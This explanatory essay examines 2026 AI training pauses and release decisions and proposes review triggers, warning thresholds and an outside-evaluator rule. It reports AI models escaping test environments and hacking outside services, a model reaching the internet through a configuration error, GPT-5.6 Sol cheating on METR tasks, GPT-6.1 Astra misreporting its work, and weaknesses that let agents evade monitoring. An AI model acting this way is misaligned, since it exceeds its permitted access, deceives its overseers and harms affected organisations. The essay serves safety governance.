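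METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Both judgements can be true because the threshold is an early warning about the speed of progress, and a company can cross it before any of its models could cause a catastrophe.

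## Did dates or conditions decide the AI pauses and releases of 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training or testing in 2026 after their models got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. OpenAI also delayed one release and cancelled another. None of the pauses in the table began on a scheduled date, and most followed an incident rather than a threshold set in advance. In every case, the company that stopped the work also decided when to go ahead.

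| What the company held back | What set it off | Stated end | Actual end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models intended for release | The July incident | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | After two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | The July incident and signs that Astra was dangerously good at hacking | More evidence that models and safeguards worked as intended | 28 August |
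| Release of GPT-6 Astra | The same signs | Sufficient safeguards | 3 September |
| Anthropic's outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Incidents disclosed in July | New practices for outside testers | By 31 August |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments | The same incidents | New monitoring, and manual review for some | Mostly by 31 August |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | An incident on 20 September | OpenAI's confidence in added safeguards | 1 October |
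| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed internal tests | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards | Cancelled, with GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November |

### An incident, then a threshold

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then reviewed the work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume.

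OpenAI described its two-week halt in reinforcement learning in the past tense on 18 August, so two weeks may be how long the repairs took rather than a term set in advance. The pause in the largest planned run had no end date, and the run restarted on 28 August after OpenAI had put new safety and security requirements in place. The company did not say what score the models or the safeguards had to reach, so outsiders could not check whether the condition had been met.

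OpenAI said it slowed down because of the July incident and signs that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Only the Critical level was a trigger set in advance. OpenAI's warning of 7 August came weeks after the incident, which did not involve Astra. The company later linked the two-week halt to the incident alone, although it had told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Most likely, OpenAI stopped the training because of the incident, then made the new rules stricter for Astra because of the Critical threshold.

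The threshold also delayed Astra's release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing the release of one of its own models because of its hacking ability. The original release date was unclear, so outsiders cannot measure the delay.

Before the release, OpenAI tested whether models would attack surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. These results suggest that OpenAI had a real reason to go ahead. But it had modelled the first test on the July incident, so passing that test didn't rule out other kinds of failure.

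### What Anthropic stopped and restarted

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate its own evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems during tests run in an outside partner's environment. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own hacking tests. For several weeks, it also paused some training environments, which are sets of tasks in which models earn rewards.

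The conditions for restarting varied with the type of work. Outside testers had to commit to practices such as keeping tests off the internet by default, checking the isolation before every evaluation and watching the model in real time. Anthropic restarted its own tests after building software that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. Most training also resumed with new monitoring. On 31 August, some environments were still awaiting human review, and others were awaiting an updated version of the software.

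These conditions are easier to check than a company's confidence because a monitor is either running or not, but a safeguard that is in place can still fail. Anthropic also found that its usual pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, so a trigger based on those tests could not have fired. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

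Anthropic had made an earlier halt in April 2026, before any of this became public. It froze changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were creating them faster than they could check them. Some training runs had also accidentally used the model's step-by-step reasoning, which may teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its environments, and each repaired one had to pass a new check before staff could use it again. The procedure still depended on human reviewers, who sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

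That spring Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old job. Most teams had met them by early summer. The effort mostly overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the incidents happened.

Both the freeze and the security work responded to warning signs rather than to a known break-in. A pause triggered by an incident can begin only after someone discovers the incident. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government website, and the authorities complained that the company took almost three months to tell them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

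### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, a research model exploited a configuration error and reached the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It restarted on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 23 October, after three weeks of training, the company announced the restart and publicly explained why it thought the condition had been met.

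During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. After July, it had kept a few outside connections for services such as logging and authentication. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI patched the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions. It said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them.

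It takes a lot of testing to justify confidence that escapes are rare. If n independent attempts to escape all fail, the highest chance of success per attempt that still fits the results, at the usual 95% confidence level, is about

3/n

If 1,000 escape attempts failed, the chance of an escape could still be as high as 0.3%, or 300 escapes over 100,000 similar training tasks. OpenAI's agents did escape during testing, so the company had to rely partly on its repairs, and only further attempts could show whether those repairs worked.

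Outside checks were limited. The day before OpenAI announced the restart, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in 2026. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

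OpenAI restarted training but kept its most advanced models off the internet. They now train with stored copies of web pages and simulated websites. The restriction has no end date and will stay until the company judges its safeguards adequate. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had warned that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. InfoCom reports that he also doubted whether the safety benefits justified the burden for a company acting alone. The stored web pages avoid some of that burden, and Anthropic had begun to limit internet access for its newest models two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

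OpenAI separated training from internet access, so it could resume most of its work while keeping the part that had gone wrong paused. A single end date for the pause would have made this harder, because the two activities were not ready at the same time.

### The cancelled October release

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a condition overriding a planned date. OpenAI had intended to release the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. In internal tests, it did not reliably stay within its tasks, ask for permission or report accurately on what it had done. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said it had failed to meet the company's requirements in these areas.

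Unlike the summer pauses, this decision came from tests before release, not from an outside incident. It is good evidence that an announced or expected release date does not bind a company when test results are bad. But OpenAI both set the requirements and judged the results, and it had strong commercial reasons not to sell a model that ignored its users' instructions. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what the company would do if a model were dangerous but pleasing to customers.

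OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI had planned to release a new version of Astra in October, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer than planned, depending on the intended day. The cancellation hurt OpenAI, but far less than a long pause would have.

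### Dates for research and conditions for safety

OpenAI sets dates for its research. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of having an AI system that could work as a research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that the company might fail completely at these goals. On 6 September 2026, two weeks before the second pause, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal.

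A fixed date is less risky for a research goal than for a decision to restart training. Researchers who miss a target can keep working, but a company that promises to restart training on a certain day may do so before its safeguards work. A date also helps a research team plan its hiring and computer use.

The research goal can still conflict with a pause, because the same company pursues the goal and decides how long to pause. When OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, it had 18 months until its target date at the end of March 2028. The 11-day pause equalled only 2% of that time, but a six-month pause would take a third of it. The goal therefore creates little pressure against a short pause and much more against a long one. When someone proposes more tests, researchers with a target date could feel the same pressure as FDA reviewers near a deadline.

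On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed one way to resist this pressure. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. Operators in other industries where accidents can kill people have long used safety cases.

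A safety case for a training run might claim that the model cannot reach the internet. It would explain how each barrier works, present the results of attempts to break through it, and describe what would happen if it failed. If the evidence did not support the claim, the run would stop. In July and September, by contrast, training continued until something went wrong.

A safety case is harder to make for training than for deployment because the model keeps changing during the run. Evidence from the first week may not apply in the sixth, so developers would need to keep updating the case. OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability. It calls them an "aspirational north star", and was still working on a framework for them when it resumed training three days later.

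In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, among other processes. It said its internal Safety Advisory Group may review its judgements at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. A safety case would help these people find a weak step in the argument, but they still work for or oversee the company that wants to continue.

### How should a wider pause end?

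The pauses of 2026 each covered one company and mostly lasted a few weeks. Some campaigners, scientists and AI developers want to pause or slow the whole field, but they disagree about how such a restriction should end.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published an open letter calling on developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Developers and independent experts were to use that time to agree on shared safety rules. The leading developers did not pause.

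A fixed term is easy to check, and companies can calculate roughly what it will cost them. But the safety rules might not be ready in time, and developers could use the pause to collect more chips. If a company triples its computing power each year, it will have about 1.7 times as much after six months, so its first training run after the pause could be larger than the one it postponed. The signatories partly allowed for this by writing "at least" six months, which makes six months a minimum, but they did not say what conditions would have to be met for the pause to end then.

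In October 2025 the same institute published a statement that used conditions instead. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. This ties the end of the ban to the reasons for it. If the danger is extreme, it makes little sense to resume just because a set number of months has passed.

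Nobody has defined how much agreement would count as a consensus, or who would measure it. If 80% of researchers thought a system was safe and 20% expected a catastrophe, supporters and opponents of the ban could both claim the evidence was on their side. The conditions might also never be met. People who think superintelligence is unacceptably dangerous will regard this as a strength, because they think the ban should then stay in place, while those who expect large benefits from it will object that supporters are calling a permanent ban a pause.

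The United States set an easier condition for resuming some research on dangerous viruses. In October 2014, after safety failures at federal laboratories, the government stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious. It asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily. The halt was to last until the government adopted a new policy on such research. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a procedure for reviewing proposals, and the National Institutes of Health lifted the pause, which had lasted 38 months.

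Anyone could see whether the government had adopted a policy, and officials did not need every scientist to agree that the experiments were safe. Before restarting normal funding, officials had to decide how to review it. But without a set date, the work took more than three years, and adopting a policy does not prove it is good. When the department approved two influenza projects under the new procedure, critics objected that it had kept the reviews confidential.

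The pause also relied on the government's control of funding and did not cover private research or work funded by other countries. The leading American AI developers raise most of their money privately, so a government would need a different power to stop them. A company that stopped alone would face the competition that Anthropic described when it dropped its promise to pause.

Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and colleagues combined a date with conditions in their 2019 article *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*. A few months earlier, a Chinese scientist had announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. The article proposed that countries ban this use of gene editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Laboratory research could continue if it did not lead to a pregnancy.

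After five years a country could choose to allow a particular use, but only if it had given public notice, openly examined the medical and ethical arguments, and established that its society broadly agreed. The fixed term guaranteed time for discussion, and the conditions ensured that the use would not be allowed automatically when the term ended. Letting each country decide avoided the need for worldwide agreement but allowed people to travel to wherever the rules were loosest.

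Countries never jointly adopted the five-year moratorium. It would have ended in March 2024, and in May 2025 three organisations representing scientists and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year ban. A term that seems long when proposed can be too short to settle the questions it was meant to. This is a stronger argument for reviewing the evidence before a ban expires than for choosing a longer term at the start.

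In September 2026, Amodei proposed slowing AI development enough to gain an extra year or two. The proposal set an amount of time to gain rather than a date or a condition for stopping. If developers would reach a dangerous ability in two years at full speed, they would take three years at two-thirds speed and four at half speed. Unlike a complete halt, a slowdown would let them keep studying improved models during that time.

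However, nobody can observe how fast AI would have progressed at full speed. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic was uncertain even with access to private data, and estimating a slowdown across many companies would be even harder. The extra time also helps only if people use it to make AI safer, and the proposal would need a way to check whether they did.

In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to pace AI development. These tools have no set end date because they are meant to let people slow development when needed. The argument for building them now is that governments and companies could not arrange inspections, agree on measurements and settle their legal powers during an emergency. Anthropic supports creating a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing as soon as possible. Someone would still have to decide in advance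 what evidence would justify using it and what would allow development to speed up again.

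## Which review triggers suit AI scaling and deployment?

Anyone who wants evidence to decide when AI development slows down or a model goes on sale has to choose which evidence counts. The main candidates are training compute, capability tests, estimated risk, incidents, changes in access or use, competitors' actions and elapsed time. Five tests help to compare them:

- People can observe the indicator in time to act.
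- It tracks the risk.
- Interested parties find it hard to game.
- Its errors cost little.
- Someone other than the interested party can check it.

None of the seven passes every test.

| Indicator | In time? | Tracks the risk? | Hard to game? | Cheap errors? | Outsiders can check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, before training starts | Poorly | Fairly | Yes, if it only starts a review | Yes, with access to records |
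| Capability tests | Yes, with a safety margin | Fairly well | No | Depends on what follows | Only with access to the model |
| Estimated risk | Sometimes | Yes in principle | No | No | Hardly |
| Incidents | Too late for the first one | Yes, for similar failures | No, if the developer reports its own | False alarms are cheap, misses are not | Often, once outsiders are affected |
| Changes in access or use | Yes, before the change | Partly | Fairly | Yes | Public release yes, internal use no |
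| Competitors' actions | Often not | Poorly | No | No, if they loosen safeguards | Partly |
| Elapsed time | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Where each indicator falls short

A developer plans its training compute before a run begins, and its chips and electricity bills leave records that an inspector can check. But a compute trigger misses progress that comes from better algorithms. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats ability as training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If overall progress doubles in speed while compute grows as before, she estimates that the algorithmic gains must be growing 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The figure is 3 if compute supplied half of the earlier growth and 2.5 if it supplied a third. A compute trigger would have missed Anthropic's recent acceleration, which METR did not attribute to faster growth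 in training compute.

Perplexity, the measure OpenAI proposed for pacing, would reflect better algorithms in pre-training but not gains from step-by-step reasoning. It also needs many developers to take part, and OpenAI has called on others to publish their figures, according to thezvi in *AI #196*.

Koessler and colleagues warn that a limit on estimated risk may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. Most companies have not even set a clear limit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

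Incident triggers respond to real failures rather than predictions, but the first serious incident may already be the disaster. A lack of incidents is also hard to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it was somewhat reassured by the model's fairly open misbehaviour, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. A few months without incidents should therefore not be enough on their own to lift a restriction.

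Competitors' actions make a poor trigger for loosening safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry. Suppose two companies may each relax a safeguard once the other has. If one wrongly believes its rival has done so, both can end up relaxing it without breaking their own rules. Safeguards on a new model do prevent less harm if a rival has already published an equally dangerous one. But companies can make this argument too easily, so a rival's release should start a review instead of changing the safeguards automatically.

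Elapsed time reveals nothing about a model, but scheduled reviews can catch changes that nobody thought to list as triggers. Stelling and colleagues point out that new methods of attack, or better software built around a model, can make an unchanged model more dangerous.

### Which step needs which trigger

Nobody can test a new model before it is trained, so planned compute is the natural trigger for an initial review before a large training run. That review can draw on tests of the developer's previous model. During the run, the developer can test intermediate versions at set amounts of compute, with a maximum time between tests in case progress comes from something other than compute.

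Internal use needs its own trigger, since a company may keep its most capable models in-house for months. The Indian Express reports that the systems behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased. Three of them finished training in July, August–September and September–October. If tests took place only every three months, staff could start using a model and replace it with a better one before the next test. A review should therefore take place before staff first use a model for practical work, and again before they give it new powers, such as internet access or permission to run code unattended.

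For public release, tests of the model's capabilities and safeguards matter most. Publishing the weights requires a larger safety margin from the start than selling access does, because the developer cannot take the weights back and other people can keep improving the model. A developer that sells access can still withdraw it or add protections later.

Incidents and patterns of use during a limited release can guide decisions about wider access if the first group of users is large enough. If one user in 10,000 would seriously misuse a model, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of including such a person, while a trial with 30,000 has about a 95% chance. The developer would also have to notice the misuse.

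### How London plans for rising seas

Flood planning offers a working model for using indicators when the response takes years. When the Environment Agency published its Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012, it did not know how fast the sea would rise. It assumed a rise of about 0.9 metres by the end of the century but also considered an extreme case of 2.7 metres. Building for the extreme case immediately could have wasted a great deal of money, but waiting for certainty could have left too little time to build.

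The agency instead set out several possible sequences of works and monitored ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the defences. Planners call this approach adaptive pathways. They identify the conditions under which the present defences would become inadequate, then count back the time needed to design and build the next ones. They also keep options open cheaply, for example by reserving land beside the river.

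This simplified version uses invented numbers. Suppose that a barrier works until the sea has risen by 100 centimetres, a replacement takes 30 years, and planners review the evidence every ten years. If the sea rises by one centimetre a year, they should start the replacement at the first review that shows a rise of 60 centimetres or more. If they waited for 70 centimetres, they might measure 69 at one review and start too late at the next. If the sea rose twice as fast, the warning level would fall to 20 centimetres.

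The agency can change the dates as evidence arrives. In its 2023 update, it moved the deadline for raising defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050, and called for a decision by 2040 on how to replace or improve the barrier by 2070.

AI is harder to plan for than sea-level rise. Tide gauges have long records, and nobody at the agency gains from a false reading. Sea level also rises by a roughly constant amount each year over short periods, while AI ability has been growing by multiples.

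### How early must an AI warning come?

Suppose that ability doubles every D months and a developer tests its best model every I months. Between tests, ability grows by a factor of

2<sup>I/D</sup>

The developer also needs P months to prepare safeguards. In the worst case, one test finds ability just below the warning level, so nothing happens until the next test, I months later. Only then does the developer start on the safeguards. If T is the threshold at which they must be in place, the warning level W has to be

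W = T/2<sup>(I + P)/D</sup>

The table applies this to three doubling times, assuming that safeguards take three months to prepare.

| Ability doubles every | Growth in six months | Warning level if tests are three months apart | Warning level if tests are six months apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 55% of the threshold | 41% |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 35% | 21% |
| 89 days | 4.1 times | 24% | 12% |

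Because the formula adds I and P, finishing the safeguards a month sooner helps as much as testing a month sooner. With tests every three months and a four-month doubling time, a developer that had its safeguards ready in advance could raise the warning level from 35% to 59%.

Testing also takes time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that one of its evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks. Adding half a month for testing lowers the warning level from 35% to 32%. Measurement error has a larger effect. If the true ability could be 2.3 times the measured one, a plausible error for recent models, the warning level falls to about 15%. Some current models may already be past that level, in which case the developer should start on the safeguards now.

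### Where the doubling times come from

The doubling times are METR's. It measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which it expects the model to succeed half the time. Human experts attempt most of the tasks first, and their times show how long each task is. METR then has the model attempt each task six times and fits a curve of this form:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/H)<sup>b</sup>)

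Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, H is the horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, since models usually finish much faster than people.

For a dangerous ability, 50% may be the wrong success rate. If b is 1, a model succeeds 10% of the time at tasks nine times as long as its horizon, so an attacker with ten independent attempts at such a task would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts help less than that in practice because they are not fully independent. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

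The speed of growth depends on the period and the tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The estimate since 2023 has a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, which means the horizon grows by a factor of 2.2 to 3.3 in six months. With METR's previous set of tasks, that estimate was 165 days. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had a measured human time, and METR estimated the rest. In March it corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements.

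In May METR added a warning that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Its page also listed some prominent models without an estimate, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A rule that relied only on METR's estimates would have had no indicator for those models.

METR updated its method in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new version adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. It puts the original plot's doubling time at four months. Models remained weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and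 colleagues, 2026), concludes that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

The warning formula assumes steady exponential growth, but growth could speed up or slow down. Cotra argues that AI's help with AI research could compound. If a developer plans for a four-month doubling time but it falls to two months, ability could reach 2.8 times the threshold before the safeguards are ready.

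Growth on benchmarks may also exaggerate progress on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's data far overstate how long a research task AI can complete inside companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* supports part of this argument. The company estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain code. A threshold for automated research should therefore rest mainly on real research tasks. Benchmarks may be a better measure of hacking ability, because a program can often check whether a break-in worked.

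A doubling of the time horizon also does not always mean the same gain in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rose steadily with task length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This weakens forecasts based on the early years of the trend more than short-term forecasts from today's longer horizons.

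### One model, three measurements

METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how an indicator can fail when it is needed. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it slipped programs into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

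The table compares METR's results with an invented threshold of 40 hours, or one working week. If tests are three months apart, safeguards take three months to prepare and the doubling time is four months, the warning level is about 14 hours.

| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result under the invented rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below the warning level |
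| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above the threshold |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given | Far above the threshold |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the highest figure is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure. METR instead used the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not significantly more capable at software and research than the best existing models.

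METR's judgement may well be right, but a rule that needs a single number would not have produced it. The people who write a trigger should decide how to score cheating before they see any results, and the right choice depends on the danger. Cheating counts as a failure if the threshold is about useful research, but if it is about hacking, a model that breaks into its own test may have shown the ability the threshold is meant to detect.

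The upper end of the confidence interval is safer to use than the central estimate. It would have put GPT-5.6 Sol at or above 40 hours under every scoring method.

### What to do with a doubtful result

In a case like Claude Opus 4's, safeguards are worth having when the chance that the model has crossed the capability threshold exceeds the cost of the safeguards divided by the loss they would prevent. If a crossing would cause a loss 50 times that cost and the safeguards would prevent all of it, the chance has to exceed 2%. If they would prevent only half of it, the chance has to exceed 4%.

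A test helps only if its result can move the chance across that line. Suppose 10 out of 100 similar models have crossed a threshold, and the test catches 80% of these dangerous models but also raises a false alarm for 20% of the safe ones. It will flag 8 dangerous models and 18 safe ones. Of the 74 that pass, 2 are dangerous, or 2.7%. That is still above 2%, so the safeguards are worth having whatever the result. With the same false alarm rate, the test would have to catch more than 85% of the dangerous models to justify releasing a model without safeguards.

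In this example, 18 of the 26 alarms are false. Responding to every alarm is still right, because one missed catastrophe does more harm than many unnecessary precautions. But people learn to ignore alarms that are usually wrong, so the first response should take little effort.

A series of responses can keep the early ones cheap. Suppose that a crossing would cause an expected loss of 1,000 units without safeguards.

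| Response | Extra cost | Extra loss averted | Worth adding when the chance of a crossing exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Restricted access | 20 | 400 | 5% |
| A complete halt | 50 | 100 | 50% |

With these numbers, weak evidence justifies monitoring, but only strong evidence justifies a halt. The case for a halt depends heavily on how much danger remains after the milder steps. If the halt averted a further 5,000 units instead of 100, a 1% chance would be enough to justify it. People who agree about the test results may still disagree about whether to pause AI because they estimate that remaining loss differently.

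### A complete rule for one model

The following rule covers hacking ability in a model a company wants to sell. It applies the 40-hour threshold and 14-hour warning level above to hacking tasks. The test needs enough long tasks to give reliable results at 40 hours.

1. **Events that trigger a test.** The company tests the model before staff first use it for practical work, before each release to a larger group and before giving it new tools. It also tests the model within 14 days of a serious incident, and after any further training that adds 10% to the compute already spent.
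2. **Maximum interval.** If none of these events happens, the company tests the model three months after the last test.
3. **Levels.** The company starts preparing safeguards when the upper end of the 95% interval reaches 14 hours. At 40 hours, it may not release the model without them, and staff may use it only on an isolated network.
4. **Default.** If the tests are inconclusive, or two reasonable ways of scoring them disagree, the company acts on the higher result.
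5. **Outside judge.** A regulator chooses an evaluator from an approved list, and the company pays a fixed fee. The evaluator sees the raw results and publishes its conclusion. The company may remove technical details but not the conclusion.
6. **Lifting restrictions.** The company may release the model to 30,000 customers once independent testers have made 300 attempts to get forbidden help from it and all have failed. After three months without a serious incident, it may apply to release the model to everyone. The evaluator has to approve each step, and must answer within 30 days of a complete application. It may refuse.
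7. **Changes.** Once testing has begun, the company can make the rule stricter for this model but not weaker.

If all 300 attempts fail, the chance of success per attempt is probably at most about 1%. The rule should include such a test of the safeguards because the model's ability will not fall while the company works on them. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing indicators this way, so that a given level of risk requires a given level of protection.

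Suppose training ends on 1 March 2027 and the company finishes its first test on 15 March. The estimate is 12 hours, with an upper end of 27, so the company starts work on the safeguards. On 15 June, the estimate from the next test is 20 hours, with an upper end of 45. The model now needs the safeguards, and they are ready that day. If the independent testers have also finished by then, the evaluator has until 15 July to approve the limited release, and the company can apply for general release in mid-October. Without the warning level, the company would have started on the safeguards in June and reached the limited release only in October.

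The outside judge is the hardest part to arrange. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not change its conclusions in response, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on private information. METR therefore warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish argued that reviewers who see more get a clearer picture. He called the METR study a good illustration of why outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. The example rule keeps that access but removes the company's power to block conclusions.

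### Cost, false alarms and smaller firms

Testing at this rate needs many skilled people. If each of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied had two models under such a rule, testing every three months would mean 96 tests a year. At two weeks each, these would occupy nearly four teams full-time, not counting tests triggered by events. METR already skips some models because it lacks the capacity. Governments could limit the burden by using training compute as a first filter and testing models less often if they stay far below the warning level.

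False alarms hurt companies more than regulators. In the example, the model's estimated horizon never passed 40 hours, so the company may have delayed a safe product by a month for its first customers and four months for everyone else. If a rival without the rule sells a similar model in the meantime, the delay may prevent little harm. This is a strong reason to apply the rule to all leading developers, but a weaker reason to drop it for one company, because the rival's model may be less capable or better protected than the delayed one.

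Acting early may also entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". The company and the evaluator should therefore review the tests and levels before each new model, when nobody yet knows how it will score.

Smaller firms mostly face a different problem. A start-up that builds a tool on someone else's model does not have to run the tests, but it needs to know when the model will be available and whether it will stay available. Conditions make this harder to predict. The rule can help by fixing the dates of decisions, as England did in July 2021, though not their outcomes. The 30-day limit serves this purpose, and the developer could also publish the date of each review and the results so far. Except in an emergency, it could give customers 30 days' notice before restricting a model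 they already use.

Some small firms would accept less certainty in return for better preparation, as SMEunited did over the EU's high-risk rules. A fixed model release date would be of little use to a start-up if the developer had to withdraw the model a month later.
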